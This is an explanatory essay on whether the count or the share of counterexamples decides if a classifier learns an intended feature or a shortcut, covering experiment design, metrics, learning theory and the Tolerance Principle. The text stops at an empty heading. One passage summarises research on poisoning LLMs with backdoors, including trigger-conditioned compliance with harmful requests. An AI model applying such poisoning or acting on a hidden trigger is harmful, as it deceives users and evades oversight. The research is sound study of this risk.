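# Whether the number or the fraction of counterexamples in training data determines which feature a model learns

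## The question and how number and fraction are told apart

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, and a set of labelled examples often fits more than one rule. Suppose a developer wants a classifier that separates computer code from prose, but all her code examples come with Spanish text and all her prose is in English. A model can label every example correctly by recognising either code or Spanish. The developer can tell which rule it has learned only by testing it on Spanish prose or code with English text. In the feature-strength study that supplied this example, a language model classified text by language.

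Such an unwanted rule is usually called a shortcut, or a spurious correlation. The obvious remedy is to add training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer: some Spanish prose labelled as prose, some English code labelled as code. It is less obvious how many the developer needs. If a hundred are enough in a training set of ten thousand, then in a training set of a million she might again need only a hundred, or she might need the same one per cent, which is now ten thousand. Research on rare classes in data has long made a similar distinction between absolute and relative rarity. The question here is whether the number or the fraction of these examples determines which of two competing features the model learns.

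### The four kinds of example

The possible training examples form a two-by-two grid, with Spanish in the left column and English in the right, and code in the top row and prose in the bottom. The developer's original data fill one diagonal, Spanish code and English prose. The other diagonal, English code and Spanish prose, is empty.

The intended feature is the property the designer wants the model to base its decision on, here whether the input is code or prose. The shortcut feature is a property that agrees with the label in most of the training data and that the model tends to use instead, here the language. The roles would be reversed for a developer who wanted a language detector. A majority example is a training example in which both features agree with the label. A counterexample is a training example in which the two features disagree and the label follows the intended one. A conflict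 case is a test input on which the two features point to different labels. Counterexamples and conflict cases come from the same two cells, but the model never trains on conflict cases.

*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) provides notation for the grid. Each example is a triplet (x, s, y) of input, shortcut value and label, where s and y are each 0 or 1. Its group is g = 2y + s. If y = 1 means code and s = 1 means Spanish, then English prose is group 0, Spanish prose is group 1, English code is group 2 and Spanish code is group 3. Groups 0 and 3, where y = s, are the majority groups, and groups 1 and 2 are the minority groups.

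Terms vary between studies. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) call the intended feature "strong", because it always predicts the label, and the shortcut "weak". Other researchers call the shortcut the stronger feature, because models tend to rely on it. Jha and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of counterexample. A "weak-only" counterexample has the shortcut without the intended feature (Spanish prose), and a "strong-only" counterexample has the intended feature without the shortcut (English code). One kind can be much harder to produce than the other. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, models often treat shared words as a sign that it does. A template can generate any number of pairs that share words but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first,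 whereas pairs in which it follows without shared words probably need a human writer.

Let k be the number of counterexamples, N the size of the whole training set, and k/N the fraction of counterexamples. The critical count is the smallest k at which the model follows the intended feature on held-out conflict cases. It depends on the data, the features, and how the model is trained. A feature's extractability is how easily it can be read from the input or from the model's internal representation of the input. Jha and colleagues measure extractability by the number of bits needed to encode the feature's labels given the representation, with fewer bits meaning that the feature is easier to extract. Fine-tuning means training the weights of an existing model further on a new task, while a linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the internal activations of a model that is left unchanged.

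### Why one training-set size is not enough

Many experiments fix the number of training examples, N, and raise the number of counterexamples, k, until the model changes its behaviour. When N is fixed, the fraction of counterexamples rises in proportion to their number. Going from 100 to 200 counterexamples among 10,000 examples, for instance, also raises the fraction from 1% to 2%. An experiment at a single N therefore cannot show whether the number or the fraction determines when the model's behaviour changes.

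Jha and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They started from 200,000 synthetic sequences and added up to 100,000 counterexamples of each kind. The networks began to behave differently at about 2,000 counterexamples, and the researchers write that they cannot say whether to understand this as 2,000, as 1% of the data, or as both. Their regressions include total size as a control, but N at most doubled, from 200,000 to 400,000, while k varied by a factor of ten thousand. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the standard deviation was 0.1 for total size and 1.5 for the count of either kind of counterexample. The regressions therefore had little variation in N from which to estimate its effect.

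The same ambiguity arises when the rare examples teach a shortcut instead of correcting one. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that image classifiers learned a spurious background from "just 100 spurious examples (less than .2% of the training data)". A reader who wants to apply this result to a dataset fifty times as large has to guess whether 100 examples would still be enough or whether the fraction would have to stay the same.

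A fixed N is the right design for some questions. In *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, Weiss and Provost (2003) asked which mixture of classes works best when cost limits the number of training examples. A developer with a fixed budget needs that answer, but it doesn't cover what to do when the budget grows.

Another problem with adding counterexamples to an existing dataset is that any improvement might come simply from having more data. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) checks for this. The experimenters added altered copies of the training texts with the opposite label, then randomly cut the enlarged set back to its original size and trained again. No accuracy changed by more than 0.04. On one set of film reviews, with training size held equal, accuracy on altered test texts was 0.615 without the additions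 and as high as 0.803 with them. The amount of data therefore does not explain the gain. However, because the control keeps the total size N constant, the number and fraction of counterexamples still vary together.

### Designs that separate them

To test whether the number or the fraction matters, an experimenter has to vary N widely while controlling k. She can, for example, keep the same 100 counterexamples and add more and more majority examples. If the number matters, the model's answers on conflict cases stay the same. If the fraction matters, the model gradually returns to the shortcut as counterexamples become a smaller share of the data.

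Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used this design on backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a rare trigger is present in the input. Their poisoned documents add a behaviour rather than correct one, as counterexamples do, but the logic of the design is the same. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in training corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). They trained larger models on larger corpora, so model size might have offset the lower fraction of poisoned documents. To check this, they also trained their two smallest models, of 600 million and 2 billion parameters, on half and on double the standard amount of text. In each of these comparisons, the model is the same and only the amount of clean text changes.

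The reverse design removes majority examples, which leaves k unchanged, lowers N and raises the fraction. If only the number of counterexamples mattered, this should not help. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, report that removing majority examples led to low error on minority groups in models much larger than needed to fit their training data. The number of counterexamples therefore cannot be all that matters in every case.

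The experimenter can instead hold k/N fixed, at 1% for example, and vary N. The fraction hypothesis then implies no change, while the number hypothesis implies improvement, because k rises with N. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) formalizes the number hypothesis. In one version, a model learns a pattern only after the pattern has appeared at least m times. A pattern with frequency p is expected to appear Dp times in D examples, so the model learns it when Dp is on the order of m. At any fixed frequency, the model will therefore learn the pattern given enough data. However, more data tends to improve a model in every respect, so improvement at a constant fraction is weaker evidence for the number hypothesis than a flat line at constant k. If the counterexamples are sampled randomly, k also fluctuates, with a standard deviation of about 3 for an expected count of 10, so it is better to include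 exactly 10.

A full grid contains both designs. Take three sizes of training set and three counts, and enter the fraction in each cell:

| | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| N = 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| N = 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Cells in the same column have the same number of counterexamples, and cells on a diagonal running down and to the right have the same fraction. Three cells are at 1%, two at 10% and two at 0.1%. The top right corner isn't useful because every training example there is a counterexample. Language again predicts the label perfectly, but in reverse (all the Spanish is prose and all the English is code), so the model again has two rules to choose from.

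Suppose that at N = 10,000 the model follows the shortcut with 10 counterexamples and the intended feature with 100. Of the six remaining usable cells, only two can distinguish the hypotheses, because both hypotheses predict the same result in the other four. With k = 10 and N = 1,000, the number hypothesis predicts that the model will follow the shortcut, since 10 counterexamples were too few before, while the fraction hypothesis predicts that it will follow the intended feature, since 1% was enough. With k = 100 and N = 100,000, the number hypothesis predicts the intended feature, since 100 counterexamples were enough before, while the fraction hypothesis predicts the shortcut, since 0.1% was too small.

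The critical count can be written as C × N^a, where C is a constant. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope a. If a = 0, the critical count is the same at every dataset size, so the number of counterexamples matters. If a = 1, it grows in proportion to N, so the fraction matters. Results can also fall between these two cases. With a = 0.5, a critical count of 100 at N = 10,000 becomes about 316 at N = 100,000, so the number rises while the fraction falls from 1% to 0.32%. The slope could also be negative. Majority examples also contain the intended feature, and if they help the model learn to recognise it, fewer counterexamples may be enough in a larger dataset.

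Two sizes of training set are enough to compute a, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the critical counts divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the sizes, but they are seldom enough to determine it reliably. If each critical count is right only to within a factor of two, a tenfold range of N leaves a uncertain by 0.6 in either direction, which is more than half the distance between the two hypotheses. A hundredfold range reduces this uncertainty to 0.3. The tenfold steps in k used in the table are too coarse for estimating a, and doubling k at each step is better.

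The slope, a, may also depend on the cut-off for counting a model as following the intended feature, such as 90% accuracy on conflict cases. Refitting the line with a different cut-off would test this. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) does this for an unrelated power law about learning to reason, using an accuracy threshold of 85% instead of 90%. The exponent rose from 1.05 to 1.10 for the simplest kind of problem and from 1.67 to 1.79 for the next, and all five settings kept their order.

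Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, do without a cut-off and fit the loss itself, the average penalty for the model's errors. They first varied the shares of two groups at a fixed training size, then added runs in which both the group's count n_g and the total n changed, and fitted

loss ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

separately for each group. The σ term stands for what only the group's own examples can teach, the τ term for what any example teaches, and δ for a floor that no amount of data removes. With counterexamples as the group, n_g is k and n is N. As a test of number against fraction the formula has a blind spot, however: neither term can rise as n grows. Dilution, the very thing that the fraction hypothesis asserts, would need the loss to go up when majority examples arrive at constant k, and no choice of parameters produces that. The estimates can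 be shaky as well. For pictures of animals in one image dataset, the fit put τ at 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ with a standard deviation of 1.8 million. Rolf and colleagues caution against literal readings of the fitted values and recommend trying other curves on the same data.

### What to measure

All of this requires a way to tell which feature a model follows. The natural measure is accuracy on conflict cases, computed separately for each kind, because the two features mostly agree on ordinary test data. The table below shows why a single average is not enough. It lists the scores of five simple rules that a model might learn on several measures, assuming a test set with equal numbers from all four cells.

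| Rule | Accuracy on Spanish prose | Accuracy on English code | Information shared with language | Information shared with code/prose | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by code or prose | 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| Goes by language | 0% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0% |
| Always answers "code" | 0% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Answers "code" only for Spanish code | 100% | 0% | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 0% |
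| Answers "prose" only for English prose | 0% | 100% | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 0% |

The last three rules all average 50% on conflict cases, so a reader who saw only the average might mistake each for a model that has partly learned the intended feature. Even separate accuracies for the conflict cells cannot distinguish a model that always answers "code" from one that answers "prose" only for English prose. Telling them apart requires the majority cells too, so Jha and colleagues report four accuracies, one per cell. They also compare cells that differ only in the intended feature. A model that uses only language must answer "code" equally often for English code and English prose, so any gap between the two rates means that the model has begun to use the intended feature.

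*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, makes the comparison in the other direction. It takes texts that contain the suspected cue but carry a different label, measures how often the model still gives the label that goes with the cue, and compares this with the rate for texts without the cue. In the running example, it would compare how often the model calls Spanish prose "code" with how often it calls English prose "code". The English prose is a control, since a model may mislabel Spanish prose only because it tends to answer "code" in general. The method then uses a one-sided significance test to decide whether the cue passes the screen. With enough test texts, even a trivial gap will be significant, so the size of the gap is more useful for determining a critical count.

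Accuracy can also stay at 0% while the model is changing. Log-odds show this change. They are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the label of the intended feature, and they are measured in nats. Zero nats means even odds, 2.2 nats a probability of 90%, and 4.6 nats one of 99%. A model that goes from −8 nats to −1 as counterexamples are added still gets every conflict case wrong, but it has moved most of the way to even odds. But log-odds measure confidence, and longer training can inflate them without changing any answers. Averaging over the two kinds of conflict case can also mislead. A model that always answers "code" with 5 nats of confidence scores +5 on English code and −5 on Spanish prose, so its mean is zero, the same as that of a model that is undecided on every case.

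Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the model's prediction. With two balanced features and two labels, it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Ideally, it is nearly 0 for the shortcut and nearly 1 for the intended feature, and Jha and colleagues use it because this ideal is easy to state. It has no sign, so a model that used the language to predict the opposite label would score the same as one that used it correctly. It also cannot distinguish the last two rules in the table, which make opposite mistakes.

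Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of test examples where the model does worst, is the standard measure on real datasets. It suits a developer who wants a guaranteed minimum accuracy across groups. It is less useful for identifying which feature a model learned, because four of the five rules in the table score zero. A model may also do badly on a group without using a shortcut, because the group is hard or has few training examples.

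These measures don't show what the model represents internally. A network may represent the difference between code and prose well and still base its answer on the language. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* tests for this by retraining only the last layer of a classifier on held-out data in which the correlation is broken, to measure how much of the intended feature the rest of the network already provides. If it provides much of the feature, the counterexamples only have to change how the model uses it, which is presumably easier than learning the feature from scratch.

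### What must stay fixed, or at least appear in the report of the experiment

Changing N also changes the number of steps or epochs in training. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a step is one update of the weights, computed from a batch of examples. An exposure is one presentation of a counterexample to the model during training, so a counterexample seen in three epochs gives three exposures. A larger dataset means more steps if the number of epochs is fixed. If the number of steps is fixed, it means fewer epochs and fewer exposures per counterexample. The result can therefore depend on which is fixed. Some experiments fix neither. Jha and colleagues trained until convergence with early stopping, which took about 8 epochs on average. Their validation set held 10,000 examples from each of the four cells. If they used validation performance to decide when to stop, as is usual,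 then 20,000 conflict cases influenced the outcome even in runs with 10 counterexamples in the training data.

Batch size determines how counterexamples spread over the updates. A hundred of them can fill two batches or appear one per batch across a hundred batches. Souly and colleagues varied both the share of poisoned examples within a batch and the frequency of such batches. They suspect that a model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the poisoned behavior. If that is right, neither the number nor the fraction of counterexamples is quite the right measure. The learning rate also matters because it sets the size of each update. Many training runs lower it over time, so in those runs an early counterexample moves the weights more than a late one. In their fine-tuning runs, Souly and colleagues kept the rate constant, and they also tried putting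 all the poisoned data first or last.

Those fine-tuning runs were meant to produce a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain a trigger. Each poisoned example was a harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, and for each one the training set also included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Poisoned examples therefore always made up half of the harmful requests, whatever their share of the whole training set, and only the amount of harmless data varied freely. A flat result in this design shows that unrelated data do not weaken the effect of the poisoned examples, but it leaves open whether closely related data that teach the opposite behavior would. In the case of a shortcut, the majority examples are data of this second kind, because each one rewards the model for using the language.

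Adding counterexamples can unbalance the labels. If Jha and colleagues add 100,000 weak-only counterexamples, all labeled 0, to 200,000 balanced examples, two thirds of the labels will be 0. A network can then do better on weak-only test cases just by answering 0 more often, so the researchers control for label skew in their regressions.

Ten copies of a single text give ten exposures per epoch but only one text's worth of evidence about the rule, so a study should state k as a count of distinct texts, for each of the two kinds. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives a calculation for rare classes that also applies here. If an irrelevant yes-or-no feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each example, the chance that it has the same value in all of n independent examples is 2^(1−n), which is 100% for one example and about 0.2% for ten.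 But a text has thousands of irrelevant properties, and among 1,000 independent ones about two would still match across ten counterexamples by accident. The model could then learn an exception (Spanish is code, except in texts with this property) and go on using the language everywhere else. Unlike copies, distinct examples help prevent this, provided they are varied. A hundred pieces of Spanish prose from one cookery site share far more than chance would give them, and a model that has learned to treat recipes as prose will pass a test made of recipes. The conflict cases should therefore come from different sources than the counterexamples.

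Finally, a slope measured on one pair of features may not hold for others. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that how training data is divided between subgroups is crucial in some cases and makes no difference in others, and relates this to how far apart the subgroups lie in the model's internal representation. Language and code may well behave differently from background and object in a photograph, so an experimenter who finds a = 0 for one of these pairs still has to measure it for the other.

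## What statistical theory predicts

Statistical theory describes how an ideal learner should weigh counterexamples. Suppose the learner considers only two rules, the shortcut (go by the language) and the intended rule (go by code or prose). Before seeing any data, it prefers the shortcut by L nats, perhaps because the shortcut is simpler or because the language is easier to read from the text. L is the natural logarithm of the prior odds, so odds of a million to one are 13.8 nats. For each training example, Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two rules gave to the label.

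Only counterexamples change the odds. Both rules predict the label of Spanish code equally well, so the likelihood ratio for these majority examples is one, however many the developer adds. How much each counterexample changes the odds depends on how the learner accounts for a label that a rule gets wrong.

### Labels with a known error rate

Suppose the learner knows that annotators mislabel a share e of the texts at random. It then meets a piece of Spanish prose with the label "prose". The intended rule gave this label a probability of 1 − e, and the shortcut gave it only e. Each counterexample therefore shifts the log-odds by ln((1 − e)/e) towards the intended rule, and the critical count is

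k = L / ln((1 − e)/e),

rounded up. N does not appear in the formula. With prior odds of a million to one and 1% noise, each counterexample multiplies the odds by 99. Three of them give a factor of 970,299, which is just short of a million, and a fourth leaves the intended rule ahead by 96 to 1. Four are enough in a training set of a thousand texts or of a billion. Noisier labels make each counterexample worth less, so the learner needs 7 at 10% noise and 35 at 40%, and at 50% no number is enough. In terms of the slope a, where the critical count grows as N^a, this is a = 0.

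### Labels with an unknown error rate

A learner seldom knows the error rate. It may write off Spanish prose with the label "prose" as an annotator's mistake, and estimate the rate of mistakes from the number of such texts. Under the shortcut, k counterexamples among N examples then imply an error rate of k/N, and the log-likelihood of the labels is

k ln(k/N) + (N − k) ln(1 − k/N).

The intended rule fits every example, so its log-likelihood is zero. When k is small compared with N, the second term is close to −k. The shortcut is then behind by about k(ln(N/k) + 1) nats, and the intended rule wins once

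k (ln(N/k) + 1) > L.

With a much stronger prior preference of L = 100, this takes 21 counterexamples at N = 1,000, 14 at N = 10,000 and 10 at N = 100,000. The majority examples now help the intended rule, because the more texts the shortcut labels correctly, the lower the error rate the learner has to assume, and the less plausible it is that the counterexamples are all mistakes. The slope is about −0.16, so the critical count falls slightly as the data grow.

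The same result follows from comparing the lengths of two messages. Suppose a sender has to transmit the N labels to someone who already has the texts. She can send the shortcut and a list of the texts where it fails, or she can send the intended rule, which is longer but needs no list. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k texts out of N, so the list takes ln C(N, k) nats, which is close to k(ln(N/k) + 1). L is now the extra length of the intended rule, and 100 nats are about 144 bits. Statisticians call the preference for the shortest total message the minimum description length principle. It also explains why the critical count falls as the dataset grows, since the sender has to give each exception's position, and positions take more bits in a larger dataset. At the critical counts above, each exception takes about 7 bits among 1,000 texts and about 15 among 100,000. The list becomes much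 shorter if the exceptions have something in common, such as all being recipes, because a single clause can then describe them all.

If the majority examples contain real annotation errors, both rules must account for them, and the critical count eventually stops falling as N grows. When the number of these errors is 1% of N, the critical count for L = 100 is 27 at N = 1,000 and 22 at N = 100,000. It stays at 22 for larger N, which is also the critical count when the error rate is known to be 1%.

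### Inputs that do not settle the label

Both calculations assume that the text shows whether it is code or prose. Suppose instead that the fragments are so short that the model can detect only that they are in Spanish. Of N such fragments, k are labelled "prose". No rule can separate these k from the rest, so the model can only assign a probability. If it assigns probability p to "prose", its total loss is −k ln p − (N − k) ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = k/N.

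A calibrated model's probabilities match the observed proportions. If 100 of 10,000 fragments are prose, it gives "prose" a probability of 1%, and if 100 of a million are, it gives 0.01%. Its most probable answer changes only when prose makes up half of the fragments. Here a = 1, and the fraction determines the outcome. More data at the same fraction only makes the estimate of p more precise.

Many inputs lie between these extremes because they contain some evidence about the intended feature, but not enough to settle it. For Spanish text, the log-odds of "prose" are ln(k/(N − k)) plus the evidence in the text. If 1% of the Spanish training texts were prose, a text with 5 nats of evidence for prose moves the model from −4.6 nats to +0.4, so it answers "prose". If the developer adds majority examples until the share is 0.01%, the same text moves the model from −9.2 to −4.2, so it answers "code".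 The fraction hypothesis predicts this dilution, which is also the correct response to data in which Spanish prose is rare. A text with 15 nats of evidence would get the answer "prose" in both cases. The fraction therefore matters less when the intended feature is more extractable.

### The Tolerance Principle

Linguists have studied a similar competition in children, who must learn that English verbs form the past tense with -ed even though *went* and *sang* do not. According to *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle* (Yang, 2018), learners extend a rule to new items if and only if it has no more than N/ln N exceptions, where N is the number of items the rule could apply to. If we treat the shortcut as the rule and the counterexamples as its exceptions, learners would keep the shortcut with up to about 145 counterexamples among 1,000 items, or 8,686 among 100,000. The tolerated share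 falls only from 14.5% to 8.7% while N grows a hundredfold, so the threshold is close to a fixed fraction.

The derivation compares two ways of looking up a word. Without a rule, the learner searches a list of all N words from the most frequent to the least, and the i-th word takes i steps. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The i-th word therefore comes up with probability 1/(i H_N), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and the average search takes N/H_N steps. With a rule, the learner first checks the k exceptions and applies the rule if none of them matches. An exception then takes k/H_k steps on average, and every regular word takes k. As Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022), in *Intolerant Data*, set out, the rule saves time when

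(k/N)(k/H_k) + (1 − k/N) k ≤ N/H_N.

When exceptions are a small share of the words, the left side is roughly k. For large N, H_N is close to ln N, so the condition becomes k ≤ N/ln N. At N = 1,000, the threshold is 144.76 with these approximations and 152.77 without them.

The table compares this threshold with the critical counts from the two-rule calculations. In the third row, N includes only the texts that look alike.

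| | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | Slope a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known error rate of 1%, L = 100 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Estimated error rate, L = 100 | 21 | 14 | 10 | −0.16 |
| Input does not settle the label | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Tolerance Principle | 145 | 1,086 | 8,686 | 0.89 |

The Tolerance Principle and the description-length result both penalize a rule for its exceptions, but they differ greatly because they measure the penalty differently. Each exception adds to the length of the message once, whereas in Yang's model it delays every later use of the rule. The two-rule learner can also switch to a rule without exceptions, while Yang's learner chooses between a flawed rule and no rule at all. Crossing his threshold therefore doesn't lead directly to the intended feature. Yang suggests that children who find no productive rule divide the items along some other dimension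 and try again on each part. In German, none of the five plural endings covers enough nouns to pass the test, but four of them do once the nouns are divided by gender and final sound. The ending -s remains as the default, although it accounts for only 2.8% of the common nouns in speech to children.

### Evidence from children and its critics

Yang counted 1,022 past-tense verbs in five million words of English spoken to children. Of these, 127 were irregular, which is below the Tolerance Principle's threshold of 147 exceptions. In *Testing the Tolerance Principle* (2016), Schuler, Yang and Newport taught 15 children an invented language with nine nouns, for which the threshold is 4.1. Children who heard five regular plurals and four exceptions used the regular ending on 91.7% of trials with new nouns, compared with 16.9% for children who heard three regular plurals and six exceptions. However,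 a learner that follows the majority would do the same, because regular plurals were the majority only for the first group.

In *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, Shi and Emond (2023) played 14-month-olds 16 items in an unfamiliar language. Either five or six of the items were exceptions to a word-order rule, so most items followed the rule in both groups. The threshold for 16 items is 5.77 exceptions. Infants generalised the rule with five exceptions but showed no significant sign of doing so with six. The evidence that the groups differed is weak, since the data were only about twice as likely if the difference was real as if it was not.

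None of these experiments varied N widely, so they provide little evidence about whether the limit on exceptions is N/ln N or a fixed fraction. Infants succeeded with 5 exceptions out of 16 (31%) and failed with 6 out of 16 (38%). In an earlier study that Shi and Emond cite, infants failed with 8 out of 24 (33%). A fixed limit of 32% would fit all three results. The children in the nine-noun experiment tolerated 44% exceptions, which suggests that the limit falls as N grows, but they were several years older and did a different task.

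Ma and colleagues object that the derivation ignores which words are the exceptions. In a list of ten words with seven exceptions, the principle predicts no rule. But if the three regular words rank second, fifth and sixth in frequency, using the rule is faster, taking 3.29 steps on average compared with 3.42 for searching the full list. They also examined recordings of eight children up to the first time each child added -ed to an irregular verb, which shows that the child has the rule. At that point, seven of the eight had more irregular verbs than the threshold allows. Adam, for example, had 62 irregular verbs out of 306, above the limit of 53.5. Ma and colleagues do not regard this as decisive, because the recordings may capture only a fraction of a child's vocabulary.

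Yang finds the principle's success puzzling. With only nine nouns, ln N approximates H_N poorly, and N/H_N would allow only three exceptions, but children accept four. This discrepancy may come from the simplification, since the full inequality also allows four. A harder puzzle he raises is that children formed the rule even in a version of the experiment where the regular nouns were also the most frequent. In that version, a full list would have been faster than a rule.

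Adults in the nine-noun experiment, by contrast, used the regular ending on 65.0% and 51.7% of trials, roughly as often as they had heard it, much like a calibrated learner. Pankratz, Culbertson and Kirby (2025), in *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, found the same tendency in 100 adults who learned two plural endings, along with a slight preference for the ending they had met on a larger number of rare words. In one group, each ending occurred with four words and equally often overall, so the Tolerance Principle predicts no preference, yet the adults tended to prefer the ending with the more uneven word frequencies. Pankratz and colleagues' Bayesian explanation is that if a learner has met some words only rarely, there are probably others she has not met yet, and the ending may apply to those too. On this account, neither the number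 of items nor their fraction is enough to predict generalisation.

### Tests on neural language models

Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, tested the principle on BabyBERTa, a small language model designed to learn from the amount of language a child might hear. They trained models from scratch on datasets that varied in size and share of exceptions. Each sentence consisted of three random words followed by the same words in a different order. The rule swapped the first two words, and the exceptions swapped the last two. The test was whether the models preferred the rule's order to one that never appeared in training.

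Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose, and it was often high even when exceptions exceeded the N/ln N threshold. It did not drop significantly at the threshold in any of six statistical tests. Repetition also affected accuracy, although only distinct items count under the principle. Models shown 4,000 sentences ten times each did about as well as models shown 10,000 sentences four times each, a total of 40,000 exposures in both cases.

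Accuracy showed the same gradual decline in a second task. The strings had 16 binary digits, the rule was that the first digit is 1, and the exceptions began with 0. The other digits were random and gave no clue to the first, so no better rule could explain the exceptions. A calibrated model would therefore assign probabilities according to the fraction of exceptions. It would still prefer 1 in every test pair as long as most training strings began with 1, so the decline in accuracy must come from imperfect learning.

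Other work questions whether language models divide words into regular and exceptional at all. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) examined how the language model GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns with -ness or -ity. It reports that word frequency affected the model's confidence in every class of adjectives, which should not happen with regular words if the model applies a rule to them and stores only the exceptions. *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025) makes a related objection to Yang's theory, that a model that learns directly from word forms does not need an analyst to decide which words are exceptions. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports that the accuracy of transformers trained on Spanish verbs depended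 more on how common a class of verbs was than on whether it was regular. The models did badly on the minority class even when it was regular, whereas German speakers use a rare ending as their default.

### How much data a random sample needs

A developer who samples texts at random may get no counterexamples. If a share q of all texts are counterexamples, a sample of N texts contains none with probability (1 − q)^N. To keep that probability below 1%, she needs 459 texts if q is 1%, and about 46,000 if q is 0.01%. The expected number of counterexamples, qN, is about 4.6 in both samples.

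The standard sample-size bound extends this reasoning to many possible rules. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, under *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, considers a learner that always picks a rule consistent with all its training examples. A rule with an error rate above ε fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−εm). If there are |H| possible rules, the probability that any of the bad ones fits all the examples is at most |H| exp(−εm). To bring this down to δ, the learner needs

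m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

The textbook applies this to rules that combine conditions on 30 yes-or-no properties. Guaranteeing at most 5% error with 99% confidence takes about 752 examples. The shortcut's error rate equals the fraction of counterexamples, so if they make up only 0.1% of the data, ruling out the shortcut requires an ε of 0.1% and about 37,600 examples. Whether counterexamples make up 5% or 0.1% of the data, the required sample contains about 38 of them on average. This number is ln |H| + ln(1/δ), so ln |H| plays much the same role as L does in the two-rule calculation. Under random sampling, the number of counterexamples needed therefore stays the same, and their fraction determines how much data it takes to collect them.

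The guarantee covers only average error on data like the training data. If counterexamples make up 0.1% of the texts, a model that always follows the shortcut meets a 5% error target but gets every counterexample wrong. The bound also becomes useless for highly flexible learners. If the learner can choose any function of the 30 properties, the bound requires 14.9 billion examples, almost fourteen times the number of possible inputs.

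### Which assumptions real networks break

Besides learning one of the two rules, a neural network can follow the shortcut in general and memorise the counterexamples, as large networks often do with minority examples. It then makes no errors in training but still fails on new conflict cases. The description-length argument counts against this solution only if storing the exceptions adds much to the description length, and in a network with many spare parameters it may add little.

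Majority examples also stop cancelling if the intended feature is harder to detect than the shortcut. Suppose the network identifies the language perfectly but mistakes code for prose, or the reverse, in 1% of texts. The intended rule then makes N/100 errors, and the shortcut makes k. If the learner has to choose one rule and estimates its error rate, the critical count for L = 100 is 123 at N = 10,000 and 1,022 at N = 100,000. The prior preference now hardly matters, and the intended rule wins when counterexamples make up slightly more than 1% of the data. Imperfect detection of the intended feature is therefore enough to turn a count threshold into something close to a fraction threshold.

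Jha and colleagues' networks began to change at about 2,000 counterexamples among roughly 200,000 sequences. If the formula with the estimated error rate described them, L would be about 11,000 nats, or 16,000 bits, which seems far too much for the difference between two features of a synthetic sequence. More likely, such networks learn much less from each counterexample than an ideal learner would.

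An ideal learner also gains nothing from exact copies of a text and reaches the same conclusion regardless of the order of the examples. Networks learn through repeated small updates, so repetition affects what they learn, as it did for BabyBERTa, and when training stops can affect it too. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) followed a small network as it learned a regular pattern with exceptions. When exceptions made up 2.5% of the data, the network's predictions for them first moved towards the correct values, then fell back strongly towards the regular pattern, and eventually recovered. At 40%, the setback almost disappeared. A researcher who stopped training during the setback would conclude that the fraction determines whether the network learns the exceptions, but in this experiment it mainly affected how far the predictions fell back before recovering.

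## What gradient training predicts

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training algorithm changes the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss on a batch of examples. How often the counterexamples appear in those batches is a matter of bookkeeping:

exposures = epochs × k = steps × batch size × k/N.

If the number of epochs is fixed, the number of counterexamples, k, determines how many exposures to counterexamples the model gets, regardless of the dataset size, N. If the number of steps and the batch size are fixed, the fraction k/N determines it. For example, with k = 100 and a batch size of 32, one epoch gives 100 exposures whether N is 10,000 or 1,000,000, but it takes 313 steps in the smaller run and 31,250 in the larger. Stopping the larger run after 313 steps gives about one exposure.

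Exposures are not the whole story, because the majority examples keep pushing the model towards the shortcut between one counterexample and the next.

### A model with two features

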